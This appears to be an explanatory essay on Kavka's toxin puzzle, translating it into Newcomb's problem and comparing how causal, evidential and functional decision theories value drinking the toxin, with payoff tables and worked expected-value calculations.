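# How updateless and functional decision theories treat the toxin puzzle

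## The toxin puzzle and its translation into a Newcomb problem

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka introduced the toxin puzzle, a thought experiment about intention and rational choice, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. You need not drink it to keep the money. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, yet it is hard to see how anyone who understands the offer could collect. At midnight you already know that by the afternoon you will have nothing left to gain from drinking.

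Philosophers of action study the puzzle for what it reveals about intentions. It also interests decision theorists, who study rules for rational choice, because the offer rewards the kind of person who will later do something painful and, at that point, apparently useless. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether such a person should go through with it. Causal decision theory in its usual form evaluates an act only by what it brings about, and it recommends against drinking. Two newer theories, functional and updateless decision theory, evaluate the whole procedure or plan that produces the act. They recommend drinking, provided that the midnight reading depends on what you will do in the afternoon. These theories are compared using Newcomb's problem, the standard test case of the field, into which Kavka's story translates almost exactly.

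### The offer

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an eccentric billionaire, the payer, offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. You know the toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and you have no doubt that it will correctly detect whether you have it. By 10 a.m., hours before you are due to drink, you will know whether the money is in your account. You also know that the terms leave you free to change your mind once you have been paid.

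Once you sign, the obvious plan is to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then not drink it tomorrow. This fails because a person with that plan does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. As Kavka puts it, "At most you intend to intend to drink it." So perhaps you will have to drink it after all, which would be fine, since a fortune is worth a day of illness. But the drinking cannot really be necessary either, because the bank will have completed the transfer long before you pick up the vial. That thought leads you back to the first plan.

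Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests committing yourself to drinking the toxin. You could promise to drink it to someone who will never release you from the promise, sign an agreement that gives everything you own, including the million, to your least favorite political party if you don't drink, or even hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would give you a reason to drink in the afternoon, and so would let you intend it at midnight. But your daughter points out that the contract forbids arranging outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or making yourself forget the relevant facts. A promise to yourself is allowed, but it would help only someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, and Kavka stipulates that you are not that person. You also remember Newcomb's problem and search for evidence that past winners were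 the people who drank, but you find none. The story ends near midnight with you gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin.

The exclusions matter because, with a hitman available, you would simply be trading a day of illness for a million dollars. Once the contract rules out all such devices, only your own view of what you will have reason to do tomorrow afternoon could support the intention to drink.

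### Why the intention will not form

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its possible consequences that you value. Tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a very good reason not to, so you cannot form the intention to drink it, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. You could easily form the intention at midnight if intentions were inner performances or commands to yourself, or if intending were simply deciding and deciding were wholly under your control. Kavka compares this to being offered a million dollars to believe that it is raining while you stand in bright sunshine. You would have an excellent reason to want the belief but no evidence for it.

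The second part of Kavka's diagnosis is that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense. Usually the two standards agree. In the toxin puzzle they conflict, and Kavka holds that you must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of your rationality, such as your correct belief that you can win without drinking. He had described the same conflict in a 1978 article on the paradoxes of deterrence, where the intentions were conditional ("if this happens, I will do that"). The toxin puzzle shows that the conflict can also arise with unconditional intentions.

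The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) classes the puzzle among "autonomous benefit cases", in which you benefit from forming an intention but gain nothing from carrying it out. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, points out that if a person could form the intention for the money and then act on it with no reason to drink, philosophers would have to give up the settled definition of an intentional act as one that the agent does for a reason. Philosophers agree that there is some obstacle to forming the intention, but they disagree about what it is. According to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, they dispute which constraints, metaphysical or rational, the puzzle exposes. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, still weighs several rival explanations. One is that the million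 gives you a reason to be in a certain state of mind, and that such reasons are not real reasons for intending anything.

Kavka takes it as obvious that you will have no reason to drink the toxin when the afternoon comes, because drinking cannot affect a completed transaction. This premise is hard to resist if reasons for acting come only from an act's effects, but functional and updateless decision theorists do not accept that restriction. If they are right, a rational person could have a reason to drink even in the afternoon, and Kavka's own account of intention would give no reason to think that this person could not intend at midnight to drink.

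### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks you to imagine a being whose ability to predict your choices you trust enormously. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version of the problem that suits comparison with the toxin puzzle. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars, and box B is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that you would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

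One argument for taking both boxes appeals to dominance. An act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, with the rest of the world held fixed. If box B is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking box B alone gets you $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking box B alone gets you nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both.

The argument for one-boxing appeals to expected value, the average of an act's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of 50 dollars, for example, has an expected value of 5 dollars. People who take only box B nearly always find a million in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always find B empty, so one-boxing has a much higher expected value if these frequencies are used as the probabilities. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Nozick framed the problem as a conflict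 between maximising utility and avoiding dominated acts.

An expected value calculation depends on which probabilities go into the average. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires that the states in a decision table, such as "box B is full" and "box B is empty", be independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, nothing you do now can change what is in the box, but your choice is excellent evidence about the contents, so the states are independent of the acts causally but not evidentially. Much of the dispute between decision theories is over which kind of independence matters.

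### The translation

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calls the two problems closely related, and the parts do line up:

| Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|
| The predictor | The scanner |
| Her prediction that you will leave box A behind | A midnight reading that you intend to drink |
| The million in box B | The prize in your bank account |
| Leaving the 1,000 dollars | Drinking the toxin |
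| Taking both boxes | Refusing the toxin |
| The 1,000 dollars that one-boxers forgo | The illness that refusers avoid |

M is the $1,000,000 prize, and c is the cost of drinking, meaning the dollar value you place on avoiding a day of painful illness. Kavka sets no figure for c. If c is $10,000, it is ten times the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up in Newcomb's problem, but only a hundredth of the prize. The payoffs are as follows.

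| Your act | The payer has paid | The payer has not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | M − c = 990,000 | −c = −10,000 |
| Refuse | M = 1,000,000 | 0 |

Refusing beats drinking by c in both columns, just as taking both boxes beats taking one by 1,000 dollars whether or not box B is full. Subtracting 1,000 dollars from each of the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem doesn't change which choice is better, because every payoff falls by the same amount. One-boxing then pays 999,000 or −1,000 dollars, and two-boxing pays 1,000,000 or 0, which are the payoffs in the toxin table when c is 1,000.

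The translation also needs a measure of the scanner's reliability, r, which is the probability that its verdict matches what you go on to do. We can set r at 0.99, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the predictor. Kavka's story doesn't supply this quantity. In it, you fully trust the scanner to detect intentions, but Kavka doesn't say how often people who intend at midnight to drink the toxin are still willing after lunch. Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act, so replacing her with the scanner requires assuming that a reading of your intention is also, to a good approximation, a forecast of your behaviour. This is plausible for somebody who has thought the whole offer through beforehand, but it needs its own argument. Whether the translation loses anything else about intention is a separate question.

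Wapner's calculation takes that supposition for granted. In his version, you state your intention to a lie detector that recognises a true statement nine times in ten and a lie four times in five, and the illness is valued at a loss of 100,000 dollars. If you intend to drink and say so, you end up with 900,000 dollars with probability 0.9 and lose 100,000 with probability 0.1, an expected value of 800,000. If you do not intend to drink, admitting it is worth 100,000 on average and lying about it is worth 200,000. Forming the intention therefore has the highest expected value. Wapner then says this result is useless to a rational person, who can foresee having no reason to drink when the day comes and so cannot honestly intend to. But his model subtracts the full cost of the illness for everyone who intends to drink, which assumes that they follow through, so the calculation cannot by itself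 show that following through is rational.

### Payment seen and payment unseen

Kavka's story differs from the standard Newcomb problem in what you know when you choose. In Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque, so you choose without knowing whether it contains the money. In the toxin puzzle, you learn by 10 a.m. whether the money has arrived, so you already know which column of the table you are in when you decide that afternoon whether to drink the toxin.

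Kavka's case therefore matches the transparent Newcomb problem, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now see-through, and the predictor put the million in box B only if she predicted that you would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full, with 1,001,000 dollars in total. Many people who would take one box in the standard problem would take both here. Yudkowsky and Soares think you should leave the thousand in box A, but they acknowledge that the most common view is that you should take both boxes. Refusing to drink the toxin has the same appeal, because once you can see that the money is in your account, it is difficult to say what drinking would achieve.

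The match departs slightly from Kavka's wording. Drescher's predictor considers only what you would do in front of full boxes, whereas Kavka's payer requires an intention to drink that isn't conditional on having received the money. If the scanner never errs, this makes little practical difference, since everyone who intends to drink is paid. If r is 0.99, someone who sincerely intends to drink will occasionally not be paid, and the transparent-box reading places no requirement on what that person does next.

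A second related problem is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will then withdraw 1,000 dollars from a cash machine and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you are there, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For you, being left to die would be as bad as losing a million dollars. Once you reach the city, do you pay? Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is exactly the transparent Newcomb problem, because the driver rescues you only if she predicts that you will pay once you are safe, just as the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that you will leave the thousand once you see the million.

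The hitchhiker case is the closest of these to Kavka's. The driver, like the scanner, detects what you sincerely intend at the time of the offer. You receive the benefit first and know you have it, and by the time you have to do your part, nobody can make you do it. The cases differ in who gains from the later act. The driver wants her thousand dollars and has saved your life, so keeping the money looks like a betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such moral overtones may be one reason some philosophers would pay the driver yet take both transparent boxes. In Kavka's case, nobody gains anything if you drink the toxin, and the payer has told you that you don't have to. Confidence about paying the driver may therefore rest partly on gratitude, which gives you no reason to drink the toxin.

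The puzzle has two versions. In *payment seen*, which is Kavka's own, you know whether the payer has paid when you decide whether to drink. *Payment unseen* differs only in that you cannot see your bank balance until the evening, after you have made that decision. *Payment seen* corresponds to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and *payment unseen* to the standard problem. The distinction matters because evidential decision theory gives different advice in the two versions. Yudkowsky and Soares find that its followers take one box when box B is opaque and both when they can see that it is full.

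### Policies, precommitments and the four theories

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation you might make, so the number of policies available to you also depends on what you know in the afternoon. If you don't know whether you have been paid, you have nothing relevant to observe and only two policies, to drink or to refuse. If you see your bank statement first, there are four. You can drink whatever it shows, refuse whatever it shows, drink only if the money is there, or drink only if it is missing.

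A precommitment, unlike a policy, binds you in advance to an act, so that your later self no longer has the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them, and had his companions tie him to the mast and ignore his struggles. A milder example is a pension scheme that allows early withdrawals but charges a stiff penalty for them. The son's suggestions in Kavka's story are mostly of this milder kind. They would leave you able to refuse the toxin, but with a penalty nobody would accept. The contract forbids all of these suggestions, so you can win only if your own way of choosing would lead you to drink without such help.

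Four decision theories give different rules for that choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your performing it, given all you know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as tracking an act's efficacy and EDT as tracking its auspiciousness, or how welcome the news would be that you had performed it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision function, the method that turns your beliefs and aims into an act, wherever anyone or anything computes or accurately models that function. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you should choose the policy that looks best from your prior beliefs, those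 you held before making any observation, and then follow it whatever you have since observed.

Followers of all four theories can accept the payoff table, in which refusing is worth 10,000 dollars more than drinking in each column. They disagree about whether, when you imagine drinking, you should hold last night's reading fixed or let it vary with the act.

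## Why causal decision theory refuses the toxin, and when evidential decision theory drinks it

One term in the formulas determines whether last night's reading stays fixed when you imagine drinking. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, separate the facts your act can causally influence from those it can't. Under CDT, you weight each fact you can't influence by how probable you think it is, while under EDT you weight it by how probable it is given that you perform the act. In the toxin puzzle, the relevant fact you can't influence is whether the payer has paid.

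### The causal case for refusing

Let q be your probability, in the afternoon, that the payer has paid. A causal agent, meaning someone who follows CDT, uses the same q for both acts. Drinking is then worth qM − c and refusing is worth qM, so refusing is better by c, or 10,000 dollars, whatever q is.

The scanner's reliability, r, does not appear in this calculation. A causal agent can fully accept that the scanner's verdict matches people's later behaviour 99 times in 100. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012), who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades before changing sides, explains that causal theorists do not deny the predictor's success, only that those frequencies are the right probabilities to use when deciding what to do. Spohn adds that the order of events is inessential. The argument requires only that drinking has no causal influence on the reading, and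 the night between the two just makes this easier to see.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that not knowing what is in the opaque box gives you no reason to take only that box in Newcomb's problem. The same argument applies to not knowing your bank balance when you decide whether to drink the toxin. Suppose a friend at the bank can see your account and will signal which act would leave you better off. She will signal you to refuse, whether or not the money is there. You would be foolish to ignore her advice, and you already know what it will be, so you can follow it even without such a friend.

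This argument matters because some defenders of two-boxing think the usual appeal to dominance is unsound. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead defend two-boxing with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. The case for refusing the toxin therefore need not rest on dominance.

At midnight, the causal agent can foresee all this. In *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, which applies Kavka's case to a problem in theology, Pittard points out that the agent will have no reason to drink whether or not she forms the intention. On Kavka's account of intention, she therefore cannot rationally intend to drink.

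van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, show the same difficulty in a decision tree where forming an intention is itself a move. You first form the intention to drink or don't, and if you do, you later drink or refuse. The most profitable path is to form the intention and then refuse. But van Hees and Roy also require that anyone who plans to form an intention to do something plans to do it as well, and this path breaks that rule. The only consistent plan that wins the money ends with drinking, and its last step costs 10,000 dollars for no return. They prove that the clash is general. Wherever you can choose to form an intention and will later have at least two acts open to you, some set of payoffs makes it impossible to satisfy both requirements.

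### Paying for a precommitment

The causal agent would much rather drink and be rich than refuse and be poor, but she has no way to make herself drink tomorrow. Suppose the contract did allow outside incentives, and at 11 p.m. a lawyer offered her an agreement that would make refusing ruinously expensive. If she signs, she will be able to intend to drink, and she can expect rM − c, or 980,000 dollars. If she doesn't, she will refuse the toxin and get the money only if the reading is mistaken, so she can expect (1 − r)M, or 10,000 dollars. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 970,000 dollars for the agreement.

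By her own standards, she can consistently pay a fortune to make herself do something she considers irrational, because signing and drinking are different acts with different effects. Signing at 11 p.m. helps cause the payment, while drinking the next afternoon causes only a day of illness. If the lawyer arrived at half past midnight, she would pay nothing for the same agreement. If she had already signed and somebody unexpectedly offered to release her at that hour, she would pay up to 10,000 dollars for the release.

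Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, which stipulates that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Before the prediction, a causal agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would have no effect on whether she gets cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that should matter to the choice itself. A causal theorist can reply that CDT already accounts for the difference before the prediction, which is the only time it matters causally.

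That reply leaves the causal agent in an odd position, since by her own theory she should act at 11 p.m. to stop herself from following that theory tomorrow. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, finds that, more generally, CDT may recommend against its own use for later choices when an act is evidence for something it does not cause and that evidence might influence those choices.

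In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) describes the causal agent's position by arguing that both the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem show that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Kavka had already said this about the toxin, and Burgess extends it to Newcomb's problem. Someone who hears about the boxes before the prediction has a reason to intend to take only one, but has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind once the predictor has gone.

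The parallel holds only if you hear about the game in time. In the textbook version of Newcomb's problem, the demon scans your brain while you know nothing about the game, so any reason to intend comes too late to be useful. Kavka's payer, by contrast, announces the terms beforehand. Burgess's claim also depends on what counts as a reason for doing something. An evidential decision theorist can say that you have a reason to drink, as long as you have not yet seen your bank balance.

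### The evidential calculation

An evidential agent replaces q with two different numbers. If she drinks, her probability that the payer has paid is r. If she refuses, it is 1 − r. With payment unseen, the two acts have these values:

- Drink: r(M − c) + (1 − r)(−c) = rM − c = 980,000 dollars
- Refuse: (1 − r)M + r × 0 = (1 − r)M = 10,000 dollars

She drinks whenever rM − c is greater than (1 − r)M, which is equivalent to r being greater than (M + c)/(2M). That threshold is 0.505, so a scanner only slightly better than a coin toss would be enough.

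| Reliability r | Value of drinking | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 490,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.505 | 495,000 | 495,000 |
| 0.60 | 590,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.99 | 980,000 | 10,000 |

The threshold is low because avoiding the illness is worth much less to you than the prize. If avoiding it were worth 500,000 dollars to you, r would have to exceed 0.75.

Using a single r assumes that the scanner is equally reliable about drinkers and refusers. Without that assumption, an evidential agent drinks if the probability of payment given drinking exceeds the probability of payment given refusing by more than c/M, or one percentage point, because one extra percentage point of probability on a million dollars is worth 10,000 dollars.

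An evidential agent's verdict therefore depends on her evidence about the gap. In one of Kavka's two versions, the agent's nephew, a private investigator, discovers that she is the first person to receive the offer. In the other, he discovers that past winners drank less often than past losers. If that second record were her best evidence, drinking would be a sign that she had not won, and she would refuse even without knowing whether she had been paid.

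When r is 0.99, however, the evidential agent can form the intention at midnight that the causal agent cannot. She can foresee that tomorrow afternoon, still not knowing her balance, she will think she has good reason to drink. She can therefore intend to drink without a lawyer's help.

The calculation changes once she has seen her bank statement, because her probability of having been paid is then either 1 or 0 and no longer depends on which act she chooses. The two acts now differ only in whether she gets ill. If the money is there, for example, she compares M − c with M and refuses. She can foresee this too, so at midnight she, like the causal agent, cannot intend to drink.

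| | Payment unseen | Payment seen |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Drink if r is above 0.505 | Refuse |

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree only when you can't see whether you have been paid, and in Kavka's version both recommend refusing. That agreement depends on the payer making the offer only once. Pittard describes a repeated version with a coin. If it lands heads, you get a vial of toxin and no money. If it lands tails, you get a million dollars provided that you would have drunk the toxin had it landed heads. If the first toss lands heads, you know that this toss will pay you nothing. But if you follow evidential decision theory and are sure you will always choose alike in like situations, you still drink, because drinking is evidence that you would also drink after later tosses, and so that you will win the money whenever the coin lands tails.

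A causal agent refuses even here. Her later choices will depend on the costs and benefits she faces at the time, and drinking now changes none of them. Pittard thinks this is a mistake and tests the reasoning on another case. Two perfectly rational people in separate rooms will each win a million dollars if at least one of them presses a button that gives a mild shock. If pressing is the rational choice, each can be certain that the other will press, so on standard causal reasoning neither has any reason to press. Yet it seems obvious that they should. The example gives some reason to doubt CDT, but it doesn't bear on Kavka's single offer, which has no later rounds for your drinking to be evidence about.

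### The price of not looking

With r at 0.99, an evidential agent can expect 980,000 dollars if she doesn't see her balance before choosing and only 10,000 if she does. She should therefore be willing to pay not to see it. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an evidential agent pays the experimenters one dollar not to reveal what is in the opaque box. The predictor foresees both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a similar exercise with a price of 100,000 pounds and traces the point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1982.

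In the toxin puzzle, suppose the bank will show her the balance at 10 a.m. unless she pays a fee to delay it until the evening, and that the midnight reading reflects whether she will look. If she pays, she will drink and can expect 980,000 dollars minus the fee. If she doesn't, she will see the balance and refuse, and can expect 10,000 dollars. She would therefore pay at most the difference, 970,000 dollars.

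The result depends on the scanner taking account of whether she will look. If it registered only what she would do without looking, she would have a 99 per cent chance of the money either way. Looking would then save her from the toxin, since she would refuse to drink once she saw the balance. Her expected payoff would be 990,000 dollars if she looked and 980,000 if she didn't, so she would pay up to 10,000 dollars to see the balance.

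The causal agent's top price for a binding agreement was also 970,000 dollars, because both agents are paying to turn a refuser into a drinker. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly regard the evidential agent's payment as a small fee to stop her later self from choosing against her wishes. But the causal agent will pay only before midnight, while the evidential agent will still pay at 9 a.m., when the reading is hours old. Paying then is hard to defend to anyone who doesn't already accept EDT. If she pays 900,000 dollars and the million is in her account, she ends up with 90,000 dollars after the cost of the illness, when she could have kept the full million by looking and refusing.

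David Lewis made the general complaint in 1981, when he wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think the best evidence for the charge is a case in which no later choice is at stake, rather than Newcomb's problem or the version with a fee. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture John, and a light in his cell then flashes in two rounds. It is red with 90 per cent probability if he will be tortured and green with 90 per cent probability if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to ensure that any later flash is red too, and his captors erase his memory between rounds. Paying makes a red light less informative, so it lowers his confidence that he will be tortured without making him any safer. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that EDT requires him to pay, but acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view about how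 to treat evidence when you don't know which round you are in.

EDT can recommend against making a free observation, and Maher finds that CDT can too, if you know that you will go on using CDT afterwards.

### Eells's argument that an evidential agent should refuse

The evidential case for drinking assumes that your act would give you new evidence about the reading. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sufficiently self-aware person would gain no new evidence from the act.

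Eells's argument extends a defence of EDT in cases like the smoking lesion, where EDT seems to recommend giving up the harmless pleasure of smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. But if the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, and you can feel that desire, you already have that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the imagined sensation that reveals the lesion.

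Most cases don't come with a convenient sensation, so Eells replaced it with something a reflective person always has, a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) calls this a "metatickle." Applied to the toxin puzzle, the argument starts from the correlation between the reading and the drinking. Neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. That cause can lead a rational person to drink only by giving her beliefs and desires that make drinking seem best. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about the common cause that drinking could provide. Her probability of having been paid is then the same whether she drinks or refuses. The evidential calculation gives qM − c for drinking and qM for refusing, the same as the causal one, so she refuses.

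This argument works unusually well in the toxin puzzle, because by the afternoon you can remember whether, at midnight, you intended to drink. If you remember that you did, and you trust the scanner to detect intentions 99 per cent of the time, you should be 99 per cent sure of the money whatever you do next. That makes *payment unseen* very close to *payment seen*. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes usually has no such memory, since nobody asked her to intend anything.

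But self-knowledge changes the verdict only if it removes nearly all of the correlation. With r at 0.99, a drinker's chance of payment is 98 percentage points higher than a refuser's, and an evidential agent drinks unless that gap falls to one point or less. If the scanner could distinguish a firm intention from a half-hearted one that the agent mistakes for firm, drinking would still be evidence that the agent's intention had been firm, and a little such evidence would be enough to make drinking worthwhile.

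A second difficulty is that people do not always do what they decide to do. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other. Either might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. The slips do not come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, so a prisoner who knows his own beliefs, desires and deliberation does not thereby remove the correlation. The same could happen with the toxin if the scanner detected a tendency to falter when you hold the vial.

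Huttegger's main worry is that Eells doesn't make clear whether the metatickle consists of the beliefs and desires you have before deliberating or after. These can differ, because as you lean towards drinking, you become more confident that the payer has paid, which may change how the two acts compare and so which way you lean. Skyrms showed that this process does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement, even under Eells's assumptions. Huttegger changes one of those assumptions and gets models in which the two theories agree in more cases. The remaining conflicts arise only when you expect not to be fully effective as an agent, as van Fraassen's prisoners do.

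Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without Eells's original assumption about how common causes relate to their effects. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells as claiming that EDT will "deliver correct prescriptions" to a person who properly monitors her own deliberation, and by "correct" he means what a causal theorist would prescribe. So the better this kind of defence works, the less EDT helps an agent win Kavka's million. Yudkowsky and Soares count Eells's version of EDT as one that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spohn accepts that two-boxing follows if the common cause lies further back than the decision, but replies that the decision itself may be the common cause.

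## How functional decision theory reaches the verdict to drink

Causal and evidential agents both refuse the toxin once they have seen the payment, and at midnight both can foresee that they will. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends drinking even after the agent has seen the payment. The theories differ in what an agent imagines changing when she compares her options. A causal agent imagines her body doing something else, while an agent who follows FDT imagines her present reasoning reaching a different conclusion. The FDT agent then asks what else would be different, including anything that other people or machines have worked out by modelling that reasoning.

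### Calculators, scribes and pink plastic

A mathematical function gives one fixed output for each input. Addition gives 7336 for 6288 and 1048, whoever does the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's way of deciding as a function too. The person's brain computes that function when they decide, but other things can compute it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. You can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

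Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. But the two distant calculators don't influence each other, and their agreement needn't come from a shared history. Humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that gave the same answers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) therefore describes the results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

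Two things can be correlated without one depending on the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink had the Paris one been green. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking lesion as this kind of correlation, because a lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning. An agent following functional decision theory therefore smokes, as causal decision theory recommends, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory recommends.

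The idea is easiest to apply to two people who reason identically. Two psychological twins in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and both twins end up with $1,000. A functional agent reasons that her twin is thinking the same thoughts, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. She prefers that both cooperate, so she cooperates. Newcomb's problem is a looser case, since the predictor's accurate model of you is in effect your twin.

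### The three rules side by side

Under all three theories, you should choose the available act with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as follows.

| Theory | Rule |
|---|---|
| EDT | EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V given OBS = x and ACT = a) |
| CDT | CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V given do(ACT = a) and OBS = x) |
| FDT | FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) |

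V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value. P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and a for each possible act in turn. OBS and ACT are the variables in her model that represent her observation and her act. "Argmax over a" means the act that makes the expression after it highest. G is a graph with arrows from each variable to whatever depends on it. For a causal agent, the arrows represent causes. A functional agent's graph also has arrows from the output of a computation to everything that carries out or models that computation.

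The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a value, recalculates whatever depends on that variable, and leaves everything else alone. This differs from learning that the variable has that value. If you learn that a sensible person took a one-dollar bill when she could have taken a hundred-dollar bill, you may suspect that somebody nearby is buying one-dollar bills for a thousand dollars each. But if you set her choice to the one-dollar bill and change nothing else about the situation, she ends up 99 dollars poorer than if she had taken the hundred. EDT evaluates an act as if learning that it was done, while CDT and FDT evaluate it by setting a variable.

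An agent using CDT sets ACT, the variable for what her body does, while one using FDT sets the output of her decision function, and her act follows from it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes FDT as placing the agent's decision process directly in the causal model, as the sole cause of her action.

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the third rule, as the recommended act on the left and as the name of a variable in the agent's model on the right. She can include a variable for her own output before she knows its value, just as you can write "the answer to this sum" before doing the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem that a program can contain an accurate representation of itself.

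In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the predictor's box full with 99 per cent probability, so the expected value is 990,000 dollars. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the box full with 1 per cent probability, so the expected value is 11,000 dollars.

### From the function to the bank account

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Kavka's puzzle, and nobody seems to have published a treatment of the toxin that applies FDT to it by name. The rule is theirs, but most of the steps from the rule to the toxin are an application of it:

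1. Tomorrow afternoon's choice is the output of your decision function, given what you will then believe, want and see. This is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat any choice.
2. At midnight, you can sincerely intend to drink only if you expect that you will. This is a claim about intention, and FDT doesn't supply it.
3. To form that expectation, you think tomorrow's decision through in advance. Your forecast is therefore a model of the function that you will compute tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares say this of Newcomb's predictor, and the application is to treat you at midnight as the predictor.
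4. The scanner reads the intention, and the payer acts on the reading. Both links are ordinary causation, like the scribe copying down what the calculator shows.

Setting the function's output to "drink" therefore changes the forecast, the intention, the reading and the payment together.

You can expect to do something without intending to, as when you expect to oversleep. Kavka also requires an intention to rest on reasons for the act. A functional agent can meet that requirement, because she foresees that tomorrow she will think the balance of reasons favours drinking. If she is wrong to think so, she may still form the intention, but then she wins the money through a mistake about what is rational.

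If the agent hasn't seen whether it was paid, the output "drink" is therefore worth 980,000 dollars and the output "refuse" 10,000, the same figures the evidential agent gets. The two theories agree here because, in the steps above, the whole correlation between the act and the reading comes from the function. If part of it came from somewhere else, as it does in the lesion case, a functional agent would leave that part out of its calculation. These figures assume that the reading tracks the act, which a real scanner's might not.

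Errors can enter the chain at two points, and r has to account for both. Suppose your midnight forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, the scanner detects intentions correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reading matches the act when both are right or both are wrong, so r is 0.892. Drinking is then worth 882,000 dollars and refusing 108,000, so even a fairly unreliable forecaster should drink.

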